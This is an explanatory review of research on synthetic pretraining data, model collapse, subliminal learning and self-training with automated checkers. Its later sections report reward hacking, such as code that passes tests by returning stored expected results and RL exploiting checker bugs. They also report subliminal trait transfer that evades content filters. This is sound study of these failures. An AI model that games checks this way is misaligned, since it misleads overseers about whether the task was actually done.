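In distillation, a student model learns from the output of a stronger teacher model. In the simplest form, the student trains on the teacher's answers as it would on any other text. A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can use those too. Suppose the teacher gives "acid" a 70% chance of being the next word and "vinegar" a 20% chance. One sampled answer contains only one of these words, but the full list of probabilities shows how plausible the teacher finds each one. When the student trains on these probabilities, the penalty is the sum of −q log p over all possible tokens, where q is the teacher's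 probability for a token and p is the student's.

Topic lists became popular in 2023 with Microsoft's phi models. According to *It's All Training* (2026), a study by the company PleIAs and several universities, phi-1.5 had 1.3 billion parameters and learned mostly from synthetic textbooks, yet matched the scores of much larger models. Later phi models included selected web text again. A model that writes from memory can invent facts, and its textbooks tend to resemble each other. In 2024 the paper *Rephrasing the Web* proposed having a small model rewrite existing web pages instead, and reported that this made pretraining more than three times as fast. Its lead author, Pratyush Maini, later worked on BeyondWeb.

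### Can a model learn from its own output?

A common objection to synthetic data is that a model can write only what it already knows, so training on its output adds nothing. The mathematical version is the data processing inequality: processing data cannot increase the information it holds about its source. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to training. Let X be the facts or skill to be learned, D the training data and Z the trained model. If training has no access to X except through D, then

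I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The proof splits the information that D and Z together hold about X in two ways:

I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

The second term on the left is zero, because someone who has the data learns nothing more about X from the model. The last term cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot be larger than I(X; D).

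For example, let X be a coin toss. A report of the toss that is right 90% of the time holds 0.53 bits of information about it. If someone copies the report with the same 90% accuracy, the copy agrees with the coin in only 82% of cases and holds 0.32 bits. In the same way, a model that learns only from its predecessor's output can hold at most as much information about X as the predecessor did. It usually holds less, and repeating the process can lead to model collapse. Li and colleagues saw something similar with a model that judged whether replies met certain requirements, which it had to infer. They repeatedly trained it on its own judgements of the same replies, and it rejected more of them each time, until it rejected nearly all.

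The inequality has this effect only if nothing else enters the loop. With an outside signal S, the limit rises:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

A stronger teacher can supply such a signal because it has learned from data the student never saw. A checker can also supply one. For example, if four answers are equally likely, checking whether a particular one is right yields 0.81 bits of information on average.

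A model retains only part of what it reads in training. If it has the original documents in its context when it writes text to train another model, the second model can learn some of what the first one missed.

Training on model-written text can also help because the text records the results of computation. The prime factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97. Writing them down adds no information in the mathematical sense, since the number determines its factors, but it helps anyone who cannot work them out quickly. Similarly, a model might need a thousand tokens of reasoning to draw a conclusion from two documents together. If the next model trains on that conclusion, it can give the answer at once.

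In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard theory misses this benefit because it assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. They propose measuring epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between the training loss curve (the average penalty for prediction errors) and its final level. Random digits score low because the loss never falls, and one sentence repeated many times scores low because the loss falls almost immediately.

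Computation cannot supply facts that do not follow from the data. For example, rewriting text cannot reveal who won an election held after the text was collected. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) distinguishes making existing information easier to use from adding new information.

### Mixing synthetic and human text

Besides BeyondWeb, three studies trained models on different mixtures of human and synthetic text: *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), and *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026).

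| Study | Parameters of the trained models | Training tokens | Share of synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 100 million to 3 billion | 1 to 200 billion | Best at about 30% |
| BeyondWeb | 1 billion; 3 and 8 billion | 1 trillion; 180 billion | 40% in the main comparison |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Mostly 1.2 billion | 21 billion | Best at 60% to 80% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Up to 22 billion | About 75 billion in the largest run | Best at 32% for general text in the largest run |

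Mixtures of synthetic and web text usually beat synthetic text alone. Kang and colleagues found that a model trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times as fast as one trained on web text, at least in longer runs. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. Their web text was unfiltered, so some of the gain probably came from rephrasing that cleaned it up. Textbooks written from keywords did worse. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds textbooks never did.

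Niklaus and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages as maths problems, tables, FAQs or tutorials. A model trained only on the tutorials had an average benchmark score of 12.3, compared with 13.8 for one trained on the best web collection. When half of the training text was original web pages, the score rose to 14.3.

The studies disagree about the best share of synthetic text, probably because they measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts varied human text, a measure that favours training on such text. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks made up largely of questions, and their rewrites contain many questions and answers. Turning pages into tables raised scores by almost 19 points on one reading test but lowered them on a test of everyday common sense. Roberts and colleagues found both patterns in one set of experiments. In their largest runs, a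 32% share of rewrites was best for general text, but training only on rewrites was best for maths and code. The model that wrote those rewrites had been trained on special collections of maths and code that the web text lacked, so the gain in these subjects looks like distillation.

Distillation is a weaker explanation for the rest, because using larger models to write the text did not help much. In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, training on maths problems written by a 1-billion-parameter model gave a score of 15.3, while problems written by a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family gave 14.8. Kang and colleagues found that text from an 8-billion-parameter model worked better than text from a 3-billion-parameter model, but that using a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain.

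Variety in synthetic text seems to matter more than how closely the text follows instructions. Niklaus and colleagues compared training text written by two small models, Qwen3 and SmolLM2. Qwen3 followed the instructions perfectly in a sample of 1,000 maths problems, but in a larger sample 7,619 of its 10,000 texts began with the same word. SmolLM2 wrote complete solutions only 68% of the time, yet models trained on its more varied output scored higher.

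*BeyondWeb* reports the largest gains. Its model with 8 billion parameters averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, against 56.6% for one trained on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. It matched that model's final score after 23 billion tokens instead of 180 billion. But DatologyAI, which sells its curation method, started from selected pages of a better web collection, so rewriting explains only part of the difference. In a smaller, fairer test, models with 1 billion parameters were trained on 10 billion tokens of good web text plus either the same text again or a rephrased version of it. They scored 45.5% with the repeated text and 49.2% with the rephrased text.

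Rewriting also takes computing power, which Roberts and colleagues include in their compute budgets. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. If a model with M parameters rewrites a share R of the tokens, reading the source and writing the new version adds about 4MRD. Their rewriting model had 1.7 billion parameters. Rewriting 32% of the tokens takes 36% as much computing as training a model with 1 billion parameters, but less than 2% as much as training one with 22 billion. This helps explain why the best share for general text grew with the budget, from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 operations to 32% at 10^22.

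The 22-billion-parameter model also predicted text better than its writer on 10 of 16 types of text, with a tenth of the writer's training compute, so the writer's ability did not limit how good the model could become. Roberts and colleagues point out that *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) had projected no benefit from paraphrasing for models above 7 billion parameters. Their result is evidence against that projection but does not disprove it, because they had plenty of human text and changed its format instead of just paraphrasing it.

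### A model that rewrites its own training text

Roberts and colleagues also ran an experiment with almost no outside help. They trained a model on 5 billion tokens of web text for one pass, then had it rewrite that text in the four formats that Niklaus and colleagues used. They trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites. They trained a comparison model on only the originals, for as many passes as the budget allowed.

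The comparison model with 3 billion parameters began to get worse after three passes. The best mixture predicted general text better at every budget. The best share of rewrites rose from 13% at a budget of three passes to 71% at a budget of 24. Rewrites also beat the best result from human text alone at all four model sizes, the smallest of which had 550 million parameters. But on question-answering tests, human text alone was better up to a budget of six passes.

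To teach the writing model to follow instructions, the team fine-tuned it on 1,000 documents rewritten by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model. The rewrites totaled 7 million tokens, or 0.14% of the size of the web text. That is too little to teach the writing model much knowledge, though it may have learned some skill in presenting knowledge.

The result does not violate the data processing inequality, because the process still used the original documents. Rewrites probably let a model train on the same facts again without memorizing the wording.

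### Expanding a small collection

A company may want a model to learn the company's documents, where each fact appears only once or twice. Models typically need hundreds or thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it, according to *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024). The researchers worked with 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. Repeatedly paraphrasing these texts soon stopped helping, because the paraphrases were too similar.

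The EntiGraph method first has a model list the people, places and concepts in a document. The model then writes an explanation of how the items in each pair and each group of three are related in that document. A document with 30 such items has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so even a short document can yield a lot of text.

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to expand their collection 350-fold, to 455 million tokens, and continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on the result. They asked the model 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the original texts. Each doubling of the synthetic text raised accuracy by about the same amount. Training on all of it raised accuracy 80% as much as letting the model consult the documents while answering would have. Most of the knowledge probably came from the documents, even though GPT-4 Turbo was a stronger model than Llama, because the questions were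 about particular, little-known texts.

*It's All Training* describes models trained only on synthetic text. The team expanded 58,698 Wikipedia articles, plus some recipes and other documents, into a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens called SYNTH. It consists largely of questions, reasoning and answers. For a fifth of the main question set, the right response is to decline, correct the question or express doubt. The team included these questions because a model that sees only confident answers learns to answer every question.

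A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH beat two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents. It led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open questions, even after the other two had extra training in answering questions. But the models that wrote SYNTH had learned from the answers of a leading AI model, so distillation may explain much of the gain. Niklaus and colleagues also tested a 2025 release of SYNTH, using different benchmarks and a shorter training run. It scored 10.0, compared with 13.8 for the best web collection. SYNTH seems to train models well for answering questions but poorly in the broad knowledge found on the web.

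### Synthetic text in published recipes

The share of synthetic text in large training runs has grown quickly. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained the model in *K2-V2* (2025) on about 12 trillion tokens. About 10% of these, or 1.2 trillion tokens, were synthetic questions and answers totaling some 950 billion words. For the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the university produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Four of the six models use the same collection of 22 trillion tokens, so the synthetic share is probably around 45%.

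Other developers work on a similar scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token mix for which DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. NVIDIA had previously rephrased only the best web pages, but for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) it rephrased pages of medium to high quality and got 2.1 trillion new tokens. NVIDIA also uses synthetic text to fill particular gaps. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that adding synthetic legal texts to the smaller model's pretraining raised its score on a legal test from 64.6 to 74.7.

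*BeyondWeb* names Moonshot's Kimi K2, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using or benefiting from rephrased text, but gives no token counts for them.

The K2-Horizon collection contains about 12 trillion non-synthetic tokens, a small fraction of the estimated 510 trillion on the indexed web. But most open datasets come from Common Crawl, a public archive that Villalobos and colleagues estimate contains 130 trillion tokens. If only 10% to 40% of those are worth using, 13 to 52 trillion remain. Developers who rely on the archive and filter it strictly may therefore already be close to using all of its suitable text, years before the web as a whole runs out.

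## When training on model output makes a model worse

Most pretraining recipes train one new model on a mix of synthetic and human text. If developers instead train each model on the previous model's output, errors can build up from round to round. The resulting loss of variety and accuracy is called model collapse. A different harm can occur in a single round, when a model picks up its teacher's preferences from data that seem unrelated to them.

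### Collapse in the simplest case

A normal distribution, or bell curve, is one of the simplest possible models, with only two parameters, the mean and the variance. Training it means estimating both from n samples, and generating data means drawing n new samples from the fitted curve. The next model is trained only on the new samples.

The maximum-likelihood estimate, which makes the observed samples as probable as possible, sets the variance to the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. This comes out slightly too low. If σ² is the true variance, the average squared distance from the *true* mean is σ² in expectation. But the samples lie closer to their own mean, which misses the true one by a squared distance of σ²/n on average. The expected estimate is therefore

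σ² − σ²/n = σ² × (1 − 1/n)

Each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n, so (1 − 1/n)^k of it remains after k rounds. With n = 100, about 37% (0.99^100) remains after 100 rounds.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate, so the expected variance stays constant. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the curve still collapses. This happens because random errors multiply from round to round. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall gives 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, a loss of 1%. Over many rounds, nearly every run shrinks towards zero, while a few runs with a very large variance keep the average up. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which divides by n, has both the bias and the compounding errors, so a typical run with n = 100 retains only about 13% of its variance after 100 rounds.

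Collapse takes longer with more data. With a million samples per round, the expected variance falls by only 0.01% in 100 rounds.

### Why rare cases vanish first

Suppose a model learns how often each word occurs in a text of 1,000 words, then generates a new text by drawing 1,000 words at random with those frequencies as probabilities. A word that occurred ten times in the original has a 0.99^1000 chance of being absent from the new text, or about 0.004%. For a word that occurred once, the chance is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A model trained on the new text gives any absent word a probability of zero, so the word can't reappear in later generations.

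Suresh and colleagues show that a word with λ occurrences in the original text survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). A word therefore has at least a 63% chance of lasting as many rounds as it had occurrences, whether that number is 10 or 1,000.

Language models can lose rare text much faster because of how developers generate text from them. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) gives the example of nucleus sampling, which draws each token from only the most probable ones, up to a total probability of, say, 95%. A single round removes roughly the least probable 5% at every position, however much text the model generates.

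### The *Nature* experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published the first prominent result in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles and measured its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average training penalty. Fine-tuning lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34, which means the model became as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

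The model then read each block of 64 tokens in the collection and wrote the next 64, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. The team trained the next model on that dataset and continued this way for nine generations, in five separate runs. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity on real articles got worse by 20 to 28 points. When they added a random 10% of the original text in every generation, it got only slightly worse.

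Given a prompt about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model responded with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The output of later generations became narrower, with more of the text that was most probable under the first model. It also accumulated errors, including text that the first model would almost never have produced.

The team generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. This probably sped up the narrowing. Researchers also disagree about whether the result counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. They report that in a 2023 version of this experiment, perplexity rose, fell again and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This result counts as collapse if the term covers the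 appearance of invented text, but not if it means that errors grow without limit.

### Adding new data to the old

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that the existing data on the internet remains available after a model is trained. They compared training each round on only the new data with training on the old and new data together.

Their mathematical case is a linear model, which predicts a number from d inputs by giving each input a weight. The first model learns from T real examples whose answers contain random noise of variance σ². Its expected error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). Each model then generates T new answers, with fresh noise, for the next round. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the k-th model has k times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, the k-th batch makes up only 1/k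 of the dataset. Its noise shifts the weights by 1/k as much, and the squared error it adds is 1/k² as large. The total is

first model's error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's error.

The amount of data is only part of the reason. The team also considered a dataset that grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's error.

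| Round | New data replace the old | Larger dataset each round, all from the latest model | New data added to the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |

The team found a similar pattern in small language models. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of children's stories, then on stories written by earlier models. Loss rose when the new stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to it. With images of faces, however, the error rose slowly even when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

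A limit on the average error therefore does not guarantee that rare features survive or that the synthetic data help. In the linear model they only add noise, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can leave a model worse than one trained on the real data alone.

### Can 1% of synthetic data do harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic result with a similar linear model and only one round of training. A share p of the n training examples is synthetic, and the synthetic answers follow a slightly wrong rule. When n is much larger than d, the error is approximately

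σ²d/n + p²c²

where c² measures how far the wrong rule is from the right one. The trained model ends up a fraction p of the way towards the wrong rule, and squaring that distance gives the second term. More data shrink the first term but not the second, so at some point a larger dataset stops helping.

According to the abstract, as little as 1% of synthetic data can have this effect. Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and d is 100. With 10,000 examples, the error is 0.01 without synthetic data and 0.0101 with 1%. With a million examples, the error is 0.0001 without synthetic data, 0.0002 with 1% and 0.0101 with 10%. A small share does little harm until the dataset is so large that almost no other error remains, but developers train language models on very large datasets.

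The three papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because they make different assumptions.

| | Shumailov and colleagues | Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Dohmatob and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Many | Many | One in the main result |
| Original data | Discarded, or 10% kept | All kept | A fixed share of the mixture |
| Error in the synthetic data | Builds up over the rounds | New random noise in each round | A fixed bias |
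| Meaning of "collapse" | Rare cases and variety disappear | Error grows without limit | More data stop helping |

The third row shows the most important difference. In Gerstgrasser's analysis, a larger original dataset makes the first model more accurate, which improves the synthetic data. Dohmatob's team holds the bias constant however large the dataset becomes. That assumption is reasonable if the model generating the text has a persistent fault, such as a factual error or a missing style, but too pessimistic if better models generate better text.

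Experiments with language models fit this reading. Dohmatob's team trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of simple stories and a GPT-2 model's imitations of them. Moderate amounts of imitation slowed the gains from more data. The team expected the gains to stop eventually but did not observe this. Kang and colleagues found patterns like those in the theory when they mixed in textbook-style text, but not when they mixed in rephrased text. Rephrased text stays close to its source, while a textbook that a model generates without a source can reproduce all of the model's faults.

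Schaeffer, who also co-wrote the accumulation paper, and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic loss of performance is unlikely because developers keep their old data and filter the new. Using a simple word-frequency model, they calculate that developers could train trillions of models before collapse became noticeable. But they assume plain random sampling, and nucleus sampling removes rare text much sooner. They expect some rare material to disappear, though they don't know how much or how quickly.

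### What disappears from larger models' text

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested which parts of language are lost first. They started with 50,000 human passages and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, for ten generations. In each generation, they trained a fresh copy of the original model only on text from the previous generation, so any damage had to come through the data.

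Rare sentence patterns disappeared before common ones, and regular word forms displaced irregular ones. The team also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Because the language at first became more consistent, a developer who stopped after two or three rounds might have mistaken the early stage of collapse for an improvement.

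Keeping a random 70% of the passages in each generation did not prevent the decline, but keeping the best 70% sustained the score. A larger model judged the passages on tests of whether a reader could recover their content. This selection is a weak form of the checking that developers use when they train a model on its own answers.

Output can also lack variety after a single round, as in Qwen3's repetitive rewrites of web pages. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning became less varied over successive generations.

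### AI text on the web

Developers also train on synthetic text unintentionally. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from the Common Crawl archive in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will pass half around the end of 2029.

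The Pew Research Center's estimate is much lower. Chavda (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reports signs of AI writing on 10% of 10,000 pages from July. The share was over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release, according to Constantin (2026), in *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship*. Much of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from the methods, since Pew counted the pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay's team combined two detectors and corrected for their errors. Pew also sampled only English pages, but this cannot explain its lower estimate, because Visokay's team found more AI text in English than in other languages.

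The web is closer to the case where model output accumulates alongside human text than to the case where it replaces that text, because old pages remain. Developers can still use archives from before 2022, although these contain nothing about later events. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% of pages from the least linked. Favouring well-known sites would reduce the AI text in a training set, but it would also remove pages from small businesses, local groups and individuals, which are a source of the unusual material that models lose first when they collapse.

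### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also acquire an unwanted trait from synthetic data that contain no visible fault. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. The teacher continued lists of numbers. A filter discarded any answer with a visible reference to the trait.
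3. They fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the numbers.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal, and it now tended to prefer owls.

The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, using 10,000 number lists for each animal. With a teacher that favored wolves, the share of the student's answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

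Subliminal learning works best when teacher and student start from the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a model to love owls shifts its internal activity in much the same way as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector. The shift affects the model's answers about animals, but it also slightly changes which digits the model writes. Training an identical model to imitate those digits produces a similar shift, so it comes to prefer owls too. A different model represents owls differently, so training it on the same digits does not produce the same preference.

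The team tested this by removing the steering vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, which eliminated nearly all of the effect. The vector also predicted which traits would transfer. For four of the 16 animals, adding the vector directly did not change the original model's preferences, and students did not learn to prefer those animals. Most of the signal is in a few places in the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work on "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Ignoring these positions in training mostly prevents the transfer.

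Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They used LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. The preference for wolves was strongest with a medium number of additional parameters, and disappeared when the team trained all of the model's parameters. It also fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they asked about animals without the model's standard opening instruction, which had been present in training. Blank's team likewise found subliminal learning only with LoRA. But OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so these results may not explain the effect in GPT-4.1.

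*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can also pass between different models if the teacher answers a broad range of questions. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the teacher only scored the student's attempts, and the student never trained on the teacher's text. The teacher's trait still passed to the student in some of the 48 experiments, though not reliably. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student sometimes moved more towards a similar colour than towards the teacher's own, so testing only for the original trait could miss the change.

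The risk seems greatest when a developer fine-tunes a model on the output of another version of the same model, a common way to produce training data. Pretraining probably carries less risk because it starts from random parameters and adjusts all of them. Removing suspicious words does not help, since the trait is not transmitted through the meaning of the text. Checking the answers may not help either, because a program can pass every test and still contain the choices that transmit the trait.

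## Training on a model's own answers after they have been checked

In maths and programming, a checker can remove many of the errors that build up when models train on model output. Developers can then improve a model by training it, round after round, on its own checked answers.

### STaR and ReST-EM

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on its own reasoning, using questions whose answers they knew. They showed the model about ten worked examples and had it write out its reasoning before answering each question. They kept the reasoning whenever the final answer was right, fine-tuned the original model on it, then repeated the process with the improved model.

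On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, this raised GPT-J's accuracy to 72.5%. When fine-tuned on the answers alone, GPT-J scored 60.0% and a model 30 times as large scored 73.0%.

The loop stalls on problems the model never solves, because they add nothing to the training data. Zelikman's team therefore gave the model the right answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and left the hint out of the training example. This helped, but when Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried such hints in *Beyond Human Data*, they got many more solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning.

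ReST-EM leaves out the hints and draws more samples. Google's PaLM 2 models wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition maths problems. The researchers kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. After three rounds, the larger model solved 41.9% of new problems. A single round with three times as many samples reached only 40.3%, so it helps to collect later answers from a better model.

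The model's own solutions were also better training material than human ones, even when each set had one solution to each of the same 5,000 or so questions. Singh and colleagues suspect that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. But in programming, with only 2,342 problems, a second round lowered the test score, probably because the model had begun to memorize them. The method needs a steady supply of new problems, which models can now help to write.

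### DeepSeek-R1 and the group-relative formula

ReST-EM discards wrong answers, so the model learns nothing from them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and returns the reward, and training makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. RLVR became widely known through the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025 and a *Nature* paper that September.

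In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues describe two models. They trained the first, R1-Zero, directly from a pretrained model, without any worked examples. It received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

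R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also reasoned at much greater length and increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although the reward did not depend on how it reasoned.

But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the second model, R1, the team first fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition and was much better at following instructions.

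DeepSeek's training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the earlier example, two of eight attempts at an adder pass. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. A passing answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and a failing one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Some programs divide by 7 instead of 8 when calculating the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. GRPO limits the size of each change to the model and penalizes it for moving too far from an earlier version.

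Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. With 16 answers per question, the advantages are:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
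| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

Every advantage is zero if all 16 answers are right or all are wrong. (Programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The model often gets all 16 wrong on hard questions. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem, all 16 attempts fail 85% of the time.

### How checker errors affect training

Checkers also need to be most accurate on hard questions. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are right, and the checker passes all of these but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it passes 20 right ones and 49 wrong ones, so only 29% of the answers it passes are right. If half the model's answers were right, 95% of the answers the same checker passed would be right.

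More rounds of training can correct this if the checker's mistakes are random, but not if it always passes the same type of wrong answer. Suppose each new model reproduces the mix of answers it trained on. With random mistakes, right answers are 20 times as likely to pass in each round, so their share rises from 2% to 29%, 89% and then 99% over three rounds. If the checker always passes the same type of wrong answer, the share stays at 29% after the first round, because the right answers and the remaining wrong ones all pass every time.

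Real checkers tend to have faults that let through whole classes of wrong answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested realistic bugs of this kind in checkers for maths answers, code and tool commands. A simple form of reinforcement learning found the bugs and exploited them to get high rewards. The study recommends testing a checker with large numbers of unusual inputs before training, and comparing its decisions with a stricter version's.

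A checker that looks only at the final answer also passes lucky guesses and faulty reasoning.

### Satisfying the checker without doing the task

Reward hacking is raising the reward without doing the intended task. One success is enough to start it. If 15 genuine attempts at a program fail and the sixteenth passes by returning the expected test results from a stored list, the sixteenth gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a real solution would.

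Researchers usually discover reward hacking only after it has happened, because they have no exact measure of success to compare the reward with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoided this problem by using tasks whose rules can be run as a program. The researchers built an exact checker and seven flawed ones, each with a single fault. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the flawed checkers while the exact one scored every attempt in the background. In every repetition, training on one overly lenient checker produced a lower true score than training on the exact checker, and the difference was statistically significant in most repetitions. A second lenient checker lowered the true score even further.

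Partial credit can also be misleading. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language in which software can prove that a program meets its specification. The model earned some reward for code that compiled, even when the proof failed. Its average reward on held-out tasks started at 0.022, meaning almost nothing it wrote earned credit, and rose quickly with training. But the paper does not treat this rise as evidence that the model got better at writing provably correct programs. Later in training, rewards on the training tasks kept improving while results on the held-out tasks diverged from them.

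Researchers can also measure hacking by planting loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds temptations such as a hidden file containing the solution, and records a hack whenever the model opens it. No person or other model has to spot the cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the idea to tasks in which an agent types commands into a computer. Neither method can detect a loophole its designers did not think of.

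### Does the training create new ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the originals overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one maths test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

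A two-problem example shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%, because before training it had a 92% chance of solving B at least once in 256 attempts.

Large values of k can make the original model look better than it is, especially in maths. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts 23% of the time. Yue's team therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for most of those problems. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing rarely works. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning, a method called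 distillation, outperformed the original at every k.

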